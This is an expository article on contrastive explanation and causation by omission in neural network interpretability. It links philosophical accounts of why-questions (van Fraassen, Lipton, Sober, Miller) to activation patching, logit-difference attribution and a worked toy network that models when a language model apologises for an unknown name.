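# Contrastive explanation and causation by omission in neural network interpretability

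## What a why-question asks of a neural network

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is an alternative that did not. Causation by omission is causation by something that did not happen, as when a fire spreads because nobody closed a door. Philosophers disagree about how many why-questions are contrastive and about whether an omission can be a cause. Both disagreements matter in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal workings. To attribute an output to part of a network, a researcher has to compare the actual run with a different one, and sometimes the part that seems to matter most was inactive in the actual run.

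Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked to say in one word which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to it, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Without the chat formatting, when it only had to continue a sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, it guessed pickleball.

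The apology for Batkin is not very puzzling, since developers train chat models not to make up answers. One explanation for the missing apology for Jordan is that the model had stored the fact about basketball. That accounts for the word "basketball", but less clearly for the lack of an apology. Another explanation is that something in the network produces apologies by default and a familiar name suppresses it, which is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues found. This second explanation relies partly on a component that was inactive when the model replied.

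An explanation of a network's behaviour has to select from the details of its computation. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every number inside the network, and in that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers already know all the low-level causal facts. But long lists of numbers don't help a person understand the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, say the same about writing a model out as one giant mathematical function. In everyday life, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) in *Mechanistic?*, people select the causes closest to the outcome, but researchers can intervene on a network at any depth and so need not stop there. Geiger and colleagues look for the details that would have changed the behaviour if they had been different.

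### Parts of a language model and ways to test them

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Researchers therefore often measure a logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Paris" minus "Rome" for a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower.

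A language model computes many layers of intermediate values between the tokens and the logits. The value that a unit takes on a particular prompt is its activation. Single units, or neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations in terms of features, which are learned units or directions that tend to be active when a recognisable concept is relevant, such as a sport or the state of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues used a set of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, puts the number active at any one token at around a hundred. Nearly all features therefore have an activation of zero on any given prompt.

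The simplest way to find out what a unit contributes is ablation, which means disabling the unit and observing what changes. Researchers do this by overwriting its activation with a baseline, such as zero or the unit's average over many prompts. Zero is convenient, but the unit may rarely take that value. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying models that score candidate replies, warns that zero ablation can produce activations unlike those in normal operation.

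Ablation is also imprecise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation might spoil the answer by destroying any of this information. Activation patching, described next, is more selective.

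1. Run the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the Louvre prompt.
3. Check how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat for other components.

Both prompts are English sentences about locations, so patching a component that responds only to the language or the type of statement has no effect. The components that do have an effect deal with the landmark.

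Patching can go in either direction. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour of interest and another does not. If a researcher copies an activation from the second prompt into the run on the first and the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. If she copies an activation from the first prompt into the run on the second and the behaviour appears, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

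An attribution graph maps many features at once for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output logits and some leftover error terms, and its arrows give the estimated effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues define the strength of an arrow from a feature as that feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to its target. They compute these strengths in a substitute model, in which features replace part of the original network. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers can test by changing features there and observing the output. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

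### Causes in a model of dependencies

All of these methods treat a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. A structural causal model makes this idea precise. It consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that define how each variable depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame level equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter's value, which is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise. The flame level then determines how well done the meat on the grill is. With the gas at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with a fixed value, such as 1, and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because an intervention affects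 only what is downstream of it.

A neural network fits this form without much adjustment, because each of its units already has an equation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the whole computation as a causal graph that runs from the input to the output, with the components in between as mediators. They describe the indirect effect of a mediator z as the difference in some output measure m between the normal run on prompt x, where z has its natural value z₁, and a run in which the researcher sets z to another value z₂:

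IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks an intervention. Ablation and patching are both ways of choosing z₂. Networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of test because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, anyone can set their individual variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain. A researcher can therefore run the network again to check a claim about what would have happened if a unit had been different.

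In this framework, a cause need not be an event, because a variable can have a value that stands for something not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Suzy, who throws a rock at a window, and Billy, who does not. Let S and B be 1 for a throw and 0 for none, and let W be 1 if the window breaks, so that W = max(B, S). The graph has an arrow from B to W because a throw from Billy could have made a difference, but this does not show that his inaction was a cause of the breakage. Identifying the actual causes requires a further test. A natural counterfactual test counts X = x as a cause of Y = y if some other value of X would have changed Y. Suzy's throw passes because the window would not have broken without it. Billy's inaction fails because the window would still have broken if he had thrown. The test gives wrong answers when there is a backup cause, but it is good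 enough for a first look at a network.

### A small network and three prompts

The network in this example is an illustration. No real model has these weights, and the numbers are small so that a reader can check them by hand. It has three inputs, each either 0 or 1:

- H = 1 if the prompt is in chat format.
- K = 1 if the name is familiar.
- F = 1 if the network retrieves the person's sport.

There is one internal unit, the "can't answer" unit D:

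D = max(0, 2H − 3K)

Chat format pushes D up by 2 and a familiar name pushes it down by 3. The "max" keeps the activation from falling below zero, as in many real networks. Three logits follow, R for an apology, B for "basketball" and T for "tennis":

R = 2D  B = 1 + 2F  T = 1

The output is whichever of these has the highest logit. When the two sports tie for the highest, it is a guess between them.

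For a familiar name with a retrieved fact, the counterpart of Michael Jordan, H, K and F are all 1. The input to D is 2 − 3 = −1, so D and R are both 0, while B is 3, and the network answers "basketball". For an unknown name, the counterpart of Michael Batkin, H is 1 and the other two are 0. Nothing inhibits D, so D is 2 and R is 4, while the two sports are at 1 each, and the network apologises. In the remaining case, the name is familiar but the fact is missing. D is again 0, so there is no apology, and nothing favours either sport, so the network guesses.

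| Prompt | (H, K, F) | D | R | B | T | Output | Probability of an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name with fact | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | "basketball" | 4% |
| Unknown name | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | apology | 91% |
| Familiar name without the fact | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | a guess | 16% |

The input H is included because of the pickleball case. For an unknown name outside the chat format, all three inputs are 0, so D is 0 and the network guesses. D is also 0 in the Jordan counterpart, but there the familiar name outweighed the chat format's positive contribution, whereas here no input raised D.

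This network is simplified. It is given K and F, whereas a real model would have to compute them from the tokens over many layers, and each might be a group of features with varying activations. The network also has no connection from F to D, so retrieving the fact does nothing to prevent an apology. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features linked to known names and features linked to known answers both help to suppress the apology.

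Even so, the network is enough to show why it matters what an output is compared with. Given the familiar name with the fact, it outputs "basketball". F explains why the output was "basketball" rather than "tennis", because the gap between the two logits is B − T = 2F, which does not depend on D. D explains why the output was "basketball" rather than an apology. With F at 0, the network would still have guessed a sport, but copying in D = 2 from the unknown name raises R to 4, above the 3 for "basketball", so the output becomes an apology. A zero ablation of D on the same prompt changes nothing, because D is already zero. The indirect effect of D on R is therefore 0 when the replacement value is 0 and −4 when it is 2, and both figures are correct. To explain the answer by a part of the network, one has to specify both the alternative output and the replacement value of the unit.

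Another question is whether D's inactivity can be a cause. An attribution graph for the Jordan counterpart would leave D out, since the arrow from D to R has a strength of 0 × 2 = 0. But by the counterfactual test, D = 0 is a cause of the missing apology, because R would have been 4 if D had been 2. Part of the disagreement is about what sort of thing a cause is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists events, facts, and the values of variables as candidates. It is hard to see what event a unit at zero could be. However, it is a fact that D was inactive, and if causes are values of variables, a value of 0 can be a cause just as a value of 2 can.

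## Why P rather than Q: facts, foils and contrast classes

The small network's answer "basketball" had one explanation when the alternative was "tennis" and another when the alternative was an apology. Bas van Fraassen (1980) and Alan Garfinkel (1981) argued that explanations in general depend on the alternative in this way.

Miller (2018) reports in *Contrastive Explanation* that van Fraassen divided a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact P that the question is about. The contrast class X is a set of possibilities, of which only P came true. The relevance relation R determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. If someone asks why the heart pumps blood, for instance, R determines whether the answer should give a mechanism or a function. A complete answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A", where A is true and relevant under R.

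The wording of a question usually leaves the contrast class X open. Van Fraassen's example was "Why did Adam eat the apple?", and Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, discusses its possible readings. The question may be why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the foil is throwing the apple away, but a poor one if the foil is eating another fruit.

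Garfinkel made the same point with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing anything, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Garfinkel held that people always explain a state of affairs relative to a definite set of alternatives.

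Fixing the alternatives does not settle which causes are relevant. Van Fraassen left that to the relevance relation R. He put few limits on R, and Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that almost any proposition could therefore count as explaining any topic. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, calls this the standard charge against van Fraassen. Later philosophers tried to answer it by specifying what kind of cause explains a contrast.

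### The difference condition

Some foils are incompatible with the fact. For example, Johnson and Christie cannot both win the same race. Other foils are compatible with the fact. Someone can ask why there was a famine in India rather than in Egypt without supposing that a famine in one country prevents one in the other. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses compatible foils to test several accounts of contrastive explanation. In his main example, Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them.

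David Lewis proposed that to explain why P rather than Q, one should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to see good friends does not explain the choice, because he had friends in both places and the wish would have been a cause of either trip.

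This account gives the wrong result for Smith and Jones if both men had syphilis. Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test because it was a cause of his paresis and would not have been a cause of Jones's. But it does not explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. Lipton finds the same fault in the account when the fact and foil are incompatible. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

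Lipton's own proposal, the Difference Condition, refers to what actually happened. In the 1990 wording that Miller quotes, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q. This difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". Here not-Q is Jones not getting paresis, and its history is Jones's actual medical history. The condition is met if only Smith had syphilis, because Smith's syphilis is a cause of P and Jones's history contains no corresponding event. If both had syphilis, the condition is not met. It gives the right answer in both cases, even though syphilis does not make paresis likely.

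Much depends on which events count as "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton admits that he has no principled way to say which absence is the right one. He also mentions cases with no second history to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer and one change of temperature. Another difficulty is that two histories usually differ in several ways.

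All of these difficulties come up in the small network. When it answers "basketball" and someone asks why it did not apologise, there is only one run to look at. The unknown-name prompt can serve as Jones, but it differs from the familiar-name prompt in both K and F. The Difference Condition does not determine which difference matters, but changing K and F one at a time does. With K set to 0 and F left at 1, the logit is 4 for the apology and 3 for "basketball", so the network apologises. With F set to 0 and K left at 1, it guesses a sport.

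Lipton suggests that people who compare Smith with Jones usually want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had not fallen ill. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in a nearby possible world, but nobody can observe that world, so they use someone like Jones as a stand-in. A researcher studying a neural network can get closer to the ideal by running the same prompt again with one value changed, but she still has to choose which value. The question "What would have been different earlier if the output had been an apology?" has more than one answer, because the name might have been unfamiliar or D might have been 2 despite a familiar name. Lipton notes that counterfactuals that go backwards from effects to causes tend to be indeterminate in this way.

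There are also contrasts that the Difference Condition does not fit at all. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, asks why a coin landed heads rather than tails. If the coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails. There is one common cause and no missing counterpart. In place of Lipton's condition, Sober proposes that X explains why P rather than Q when three things hold:

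1. X, P and not-Q are all true.
2. X adequately describes events or processes that cause P and also cause not-Q.
3. X makes P more probable than Q, or Pr_X(P) > Pr_X(Q).

This covers both the coin and the two patients. It also applies easily to a language model, which assigns a probability to every output. Suppose the small network receives the familiar name without the fact and samples its output from its probabilities. "Basketball" and "tennis" then have probabilities of 42% each, and an apology has 16%. If the output is "basketball", the network's state explains why it was "basketball" rather than an apology, but not why it was "basketball" rather than "tennis". On Sober's account nothing explains the latter, because the two were equally likely.

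### Whether a contrast is one question or two

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions need no special theory because "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?". Lipton takes this to mean that one first explains P and then points out that P excluded Q.

The procedure fails for compatible foils, since Smith's paresis did nothing to protect Jones. Lipton argues that it fails for incompatible foils too. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does especially well. The altitude explains why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he won rather than Williams, who also does especially well at altitude. Yet Johnson's win ruled out a win by either rival, so on Temple's view anything that explained one contrast would have to explain the other.

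In a later book, Lipton added that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. In his example, which Gijsbers discusses, Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* one evening rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out. John Carroll, who defended a view like Temple's, replied that the preference explains why Lipton went to *Jumpers*, with no contrast needed. Gijsbers answers with a man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. This man also prefers contemporary plays, but it would be bizarre to give that preference as the reason he went to *Jumpers*.

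According to Gijsbers, the contrastive question adds permission to assume that the man saw one play or the other. Temple could allow for this by adding "you may assume that either P or Q" to his two questions. But given that assumption, explaining P already explains why Q did not happen, so only one thing is left to explain. Gijsbers considers this objection decisive, and for incompatible foils it is hard to answer.

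When the foil is compatible with the fact, however, as in the question about Smith and Jones, Gijsbers holds that there are really two questions: why did Smith contract paresis rather than stay healthy, and why did Jones stay healthy rather than contract it? Answering them requires applying the same generalisation about syphilis to each man in turn. Temple was therefore partly right about cases like this, although each question still has its own foil.

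### Whether every explanation has a foil

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel thought that all explanations are contrastive. Salmon disagreed because of cases in which something improbable happens. Suppose someone draws a green ball at random from an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red ones. Salmon thought that the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red. If so, not all explanations are contrastive.

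Sober accepts both of Salmon's judgements but not the conclusion. He argues that a contrastive explanation needs a foil, but the foil need not be red. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, since the probability of purple is zero. For Sober, it doesn't matter that nobody was thinking of purple, because what comes to mind is a matter of psychology, and Salmon's kind of theory is about what the world is like. This preserves the claim that every explanation has a foil, though it does so by allowing foils that no one would ask about.

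Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* surveys the wider dispute. The usual argument for contrast is that a question such as "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" is ambiguous until someone supplies a foil. It could mean green rather than yellow, or burning rather than not burning. Paul Markwick objected that a person may want to know what produced the green colour without having any other colour in mind.

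Khalifa answers Markwick by treating "Why P?" as the limiting case "Why P rather than not-P?". Michael Strevens had objected that explaining P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P did not occur, whereas explaining P does not. This objection looks weak, because not-P failing to occur is the same thing as P occurring. A better objection is that the move is empty. Gijsbers adopted it in 2011 to get a unified theory, but wrote in 2018 that its only purpose was to save the contrastive view.

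Khalifa further supports his defence by modelling explanation on how people answer complaints about their conduct. On this account, a foil is something a person could reasonably have expected in the same circumstances. Copernicus's critics asked why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting with the seasons, because a moving Earth should have made them shift. Khalifa also reports Eric Barnes's 1994 proposal that P and Q must both be possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. Every token in a language model's vocabulary meets Barnes's condition, because one process scores them all. Khalifa's condition is much narrower. Nobody expects "Tuesday" as the answer to a question about Michael Jordan's sport, so asking why the model did not output it has little point.

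Shan concludes that neither side has proved its view. Translating every contrastive explanation into a non-contrastive one would not show that all explanation is non-contrastive, because the reverse translation might also be possible. The choice between the two forms would then be a matter of convention. The argument for the opposite view has the same gap. In 2018 Gijsbers proposed a compromise in which a contrastive explanation partially explains a plain fact, and a full explanation would cover every possible contrast. Shan points out that no one ever gives such a full explanation.

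The dispute has little effect on interpretability. Since only logit differences matter, "Why did it say 'basketball'?" already involves a comparison with other outputs, and the practical issue is which outputs to include.

### Contrast in structural models and in logic

Miller turned the Difference Condition into a definition within structural causal models. He distinguishes two types of question. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", concerns one situation and an outcome that did not happen in it. A bi-factual question, "Why P here but Q there?", concerns two actual situations. It may compare two inputs to one algorithm, or an algorithm before and after an update. Miller first called these alternative and congruent questions, respectively.

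For a counterfactual question, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = x′, that meets five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation, which one reaches by intervening on the model, X = x′ is at least part of a cause of Q.
4. Every variable in X has a different value in x and in x′.
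5. No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

Miller's example is an algorithm that classifies arthropods by their features. An explanation of why it classified an image as a bee rather than a fly should cite the stinger (present rather than absent) and the wings (four rather than two). The six legs are also a cause of the bee classification, but condition 4 excludes this cause because flies have six legs too. In the small network, one contrastive cause of "basketball" rather than an apology is the pair D = 0 and D = 2, so the cause is also a contrast, between two values of D. In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller distinguishes the two contrasts by using "foil" only for an alternative outcome and "counterfactual" for the case in which the cause is missing.

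In Miller's sense, an explanation must also tell the listener something new. Miller took this part of his definition from an early definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that the early definition has problems. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and that the listener doesn't know which of them occurred, if any. The early definition provides no explanation of the fire, because it applies only if there is a fire in every situation the listener considers possible. In other examples it includes irrelevant details. McAreavey and Liu repair Miller's definition by replacing this part with newer definitions and leaving the contrastive part mostly unchanged.

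Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use logic instead of causal equations. Given two cases, their method produces three formulas, which describe what is special about the first case, what is special about the second, and the context they share. Each case's own formula, combined with the shared context, must guarantee that case's outcome. The three formulas must have the shortest possible total length and, among equally short solutions, put as much as possible into the shared context.

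The small network is simple enough to work this out by hand. The question is why it answered "basketball" when given the familiar name with the fact but apologised when given the unknown name. Both prompts are in chat format, so the shared context is H = 1. The formula for the first prompt is K = 1 (the name is familiar) and F = 1 (the fact is present), and for the second it is K = 0. The second formula leaves out the missing fact because an unfamiliar name in chat format produces an apology with or without it.

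For questions about a single case, Geibinger and colleagues found that two natural approaches can disagree. One looks for the smallest change that would switch the label, and the other looks for the simplest reasons for each label. In their example, a classifier labels a bird a pelican rather than a seagull. The bird is large and white, with webbed feet and a pouch under its beak. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird, but the shortest set of reasons for calling any bird a seagull mentions a grey wing, which this bird lacks. Geibinger and colleagues also prove that finding the best answer to several of their problems, including the one about two cases, is complete for a complexity class above NP, so exact solutions are unlikely to be practical for large networks.

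### Inferring a foil that nobody stated

In ordinary conversation, people rarely state the foil. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg investigated how listeners work out which foil the speaker has in mind. They wrote 15 short stories, with three variations on each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Frank is too warm in a room with a window and an air conditioner, and Sally opens the window. Someone then asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The possible foils are that Frank opens it, that Sally leaves it closed, and that she turns on the air conditioning.

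Besch and Gerstenberg divided 200 people into four groups of about 50. One group chose the foil they thought the questioner meant. Each of the other groups saw the same three alternatives but answered a different question: what could happen next (before learning what Sally did), which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The researchers then compared how often people picked each alternative.

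| Question put to the group | Correlation with the choice of foil | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |

Combining all three sets of answers raised the share of variance explained only to 72%. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that listeners mainly consider what the questioner would have expected in hindsight. In one variation, only Frank wants cooler air and opening the window would not help much. A listener who learns that Sally opened it anyway may suppose that she was trying to cool the room, which makes the air conditioning the obvious foil. The result is plausible, but the question "What could have happened instead?" had an advantage over the others because it is close to a paraphrase of asking for the foil.

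Four language models then did the same tasks, with 50 sampled answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Picking at random would match in about 5. For GPT-5.2 and Llama, the answers about what could have happened instead again best predicted the choice of foil, though they explained only 37% and 31% of the variance. In a stricter test of predicting individual choices, the answers to none of the three questions did better than assuming that all foils were equally likely. The method may partly explain this failure, because repeated samples from one model vary less than the answers of 50 people and the test heavily penalises confident mistakes.

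The study used few scenarios and gave participants a fixed list of foils. It also used written text, which lacks the spoken stress ("Why did *Sally* open the window?") that often reveals the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

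## How the choice of alternative output changes the mechanism found

A person asking a why-question can leave the listener to guess the foil, but a researcher explaining a network's output has to choose one because she needs a number to explain. That number is often the logit difference between the actual output and the foil. She then works out how much each token of the prompt, or each unit inside the network, contributed to the difference, which is called contrastive attribution.

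### What the subtraction removes and what it can hide

The last step of a language model is normally linear. By then the network has turned the prompt into a list of values, h. Each output has its own list of weights, w, and its logit is w · h, the sum of the values multiplied by the weights. For a fact P and a foil Q,

logit(P) − logit(Q) = (w_P − w_Q) · h

Anything in h that adds the same amount to both logits cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. In the small network, h consists of D, F and a constant 1, with weights (2, 0, 0) for an apology, (0, 2, 1) for "basketball" and (0, 0, 1) for "tennis". Subtracting the "tennis" weights from the "basketball" weights gives (0, 2, 0), where D has no weight. Subtracting the apology weights instead gives (−2, 2, 1), where D lowers the "basketball" logit relative to the apology logit.

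Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Some components raise the logits of both names because a name fits there. Subtracting the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit cancels their effect and leaves that of the components that favour one name over the other. If the question were why the model produced a name at all, "John" would be the wrong foil, because the subtraction would remove the effect of the components that answer it.

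The subtraction can also mislead, because a difference grows whether the first logit rises or the second falls. When the small network receives the unknown name, B − R is 1 − 4 = −3. Setting D to zero raises the difference to 1, but only because R falls to 0. The logit for "basketball", B, is still 1, and the network's output is a guess between two sports. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages a model can produce the same pattern by lowering a foil that had a high probability, so they recommend also checking the individual logits.

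A logit difference also ignores all outputs other than the two it compares. Suppose the small network has the fact but the name is unfamiliar, so that H = 1, K = 0 and F = 1. B − T is still 2, but the network outputs an apology. F would correctly explain why "basketball" scored higher than "tennis", even though the network output neither word.

One alternative is to measure the answer's probability by itself, which in effect makes every other output a foil. A rise in probability then doesn't show whether the answer's logit rose or its rivals' logits fell. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can also raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that the mechanism seemed more concentrated at the last token of the subject's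 name when measured with probability than with logit difference. When the second prompt had a different subject, the ratio used to compare token positions was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When the researchers added random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

### One fact and two foils

The table shows what happens to the small network's answer about the familiar name when one input changes.

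| Change to the prompt | B | T | R | B − T | B − R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | "basketball" |
| F set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | a guess |
| K set to 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | apology |

The main cause of the output "basketball" depends on the alternative it is compared with. When the alternative is "tennis", the retrieved fact (F) accounts for the whole difference and the familiar name (K) for none of it. When the alternative is an apology, the familiar name matters most. Setting K to 0 lowers the difference by 4 and makes the network apologise, whereas setting F to 0 lowers it by only 2 and does not cause an apology.

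Explaining the logit of "basketball" alone would give the same result as using "tennis" as the foil, since B falls when F goes to 0 but doesn't change when K goes to 0. A researcher who used that measure would not discover that familiarity matters.

She might try to avoid choosing a foil by comparing the answer with all the options together. For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures how the correct option's logit changes relative to the mean logit of all four options, in order to catch components that help the correct answer by lowering the others. In the small network, B exceeds the mean of the three logits by 5/3. Setting F alone or K alone to 0 reduces this difference to 1/3. The measure therefore detects both causes, but it ranks them equally and no longer shows which foil each one worked against.

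### Contrasts between labels and between words

Researchers first tried foils on classifiers, which have few possible outputs. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) projected h onto the direction w_P − w_Q, discarding everything that did not help separate the two labels. They measured a factor's effect by how much removing it lowered the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. In the small network, setting K to 0 reduces the share of "basketball" from 95% to 27% when the foil is an apology, an effect of 0.68, but the effect is 0 when the foil is "tennis".

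In one task, Jacovi and colleagues had a RoBERTa model decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had found that models tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share words. Removing the information about shared words from the model, which was 90.1% accurate, had an effect of 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and 0.006 with "contradicts". The model therefore used word overlap to choose between "follows" and "neutral", but hardly at all to choose between "follows" and "contradicts". Negation words favored "contradicts" more strongly over "follows" (0.195) than over "neutral" (0.051).

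Another task was to choose a person's profession from 27 options, based on a short biography. Gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the dataset, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. When the researchers instead masked names and pronouns, the effect on "paralegal" was about 0.105 against "attorney" but only 0.0002 against "composer". A check for gender bias that used "composer" as the foil would therefore have missed this effect.

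The method for removing a concept deleted only linear traces of it from the final layer, so a result near zero doesn't rule out that the model used the concept in earlier layers.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive explanation to next-word prediction. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually gave the most credit to the last word, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing" ending. Contrastive attribution credited "dog" with favouring "barking" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

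They adapted three existing methods. Two use gradients, which measure how a very small change in an input would affect the output. The third, erasure, removes a token completely. If q is the model's score for an output, the contrastive credit for token i is

[q(P) − q(P without i)] − [q(Q) − q(Q without i)]

These methods can disagree about the small network even with the right foil. With an apology as the foil, erasure gives K a credit of (3 − 3) − (0 − 4) = 4 and F a credit of 2. Gradient × input, which multiplies each input by its gradient, gives F a credit of 2 and K nothing. The input to D is −1, so a tiny change in K leaves D at zero. Only a larger change in K, such as erasing it, makes the network produce the apology that the familiar name prevented.

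Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, in which a single word determines which is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They scored each method by how highly it ranked the determining word, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on.

| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
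|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Adding a foil, or alternative output, helped every time, but random rankings already scored 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo. It was unclear whether foils helped when GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, and people most often want explanations for errors.

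In a user study, ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 would prefer. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Adding a foil raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for gradient × input and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure. The students called 46.5% of the erasure explanations useful without a foil and 64.9% with one, a much larger increase than in their accuracy.

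### What later tests found

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, questioned whether the foil makes much difference. They compared explanations with and without a foil on four text-classification datasets, using three types of model, each in three sizes. They also asked people to mark the relevant words in 100 biographies from these datasets. The two kinds of explanation agreed closely, for both models and people, and the models' explanations matched the human ones equally well with or without a foil.

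This is compatible with the earlier results. A word like "surgery" in a dentist's biography is evidence against most other professions, just as F in the small network supports "basketball" against both foils. Average agreement can be high even if the foil matters a great deal for a few pairs, such as "paralegal" and "attorney". But the high agreement suggests that a foil often adds little in ordinary classification.

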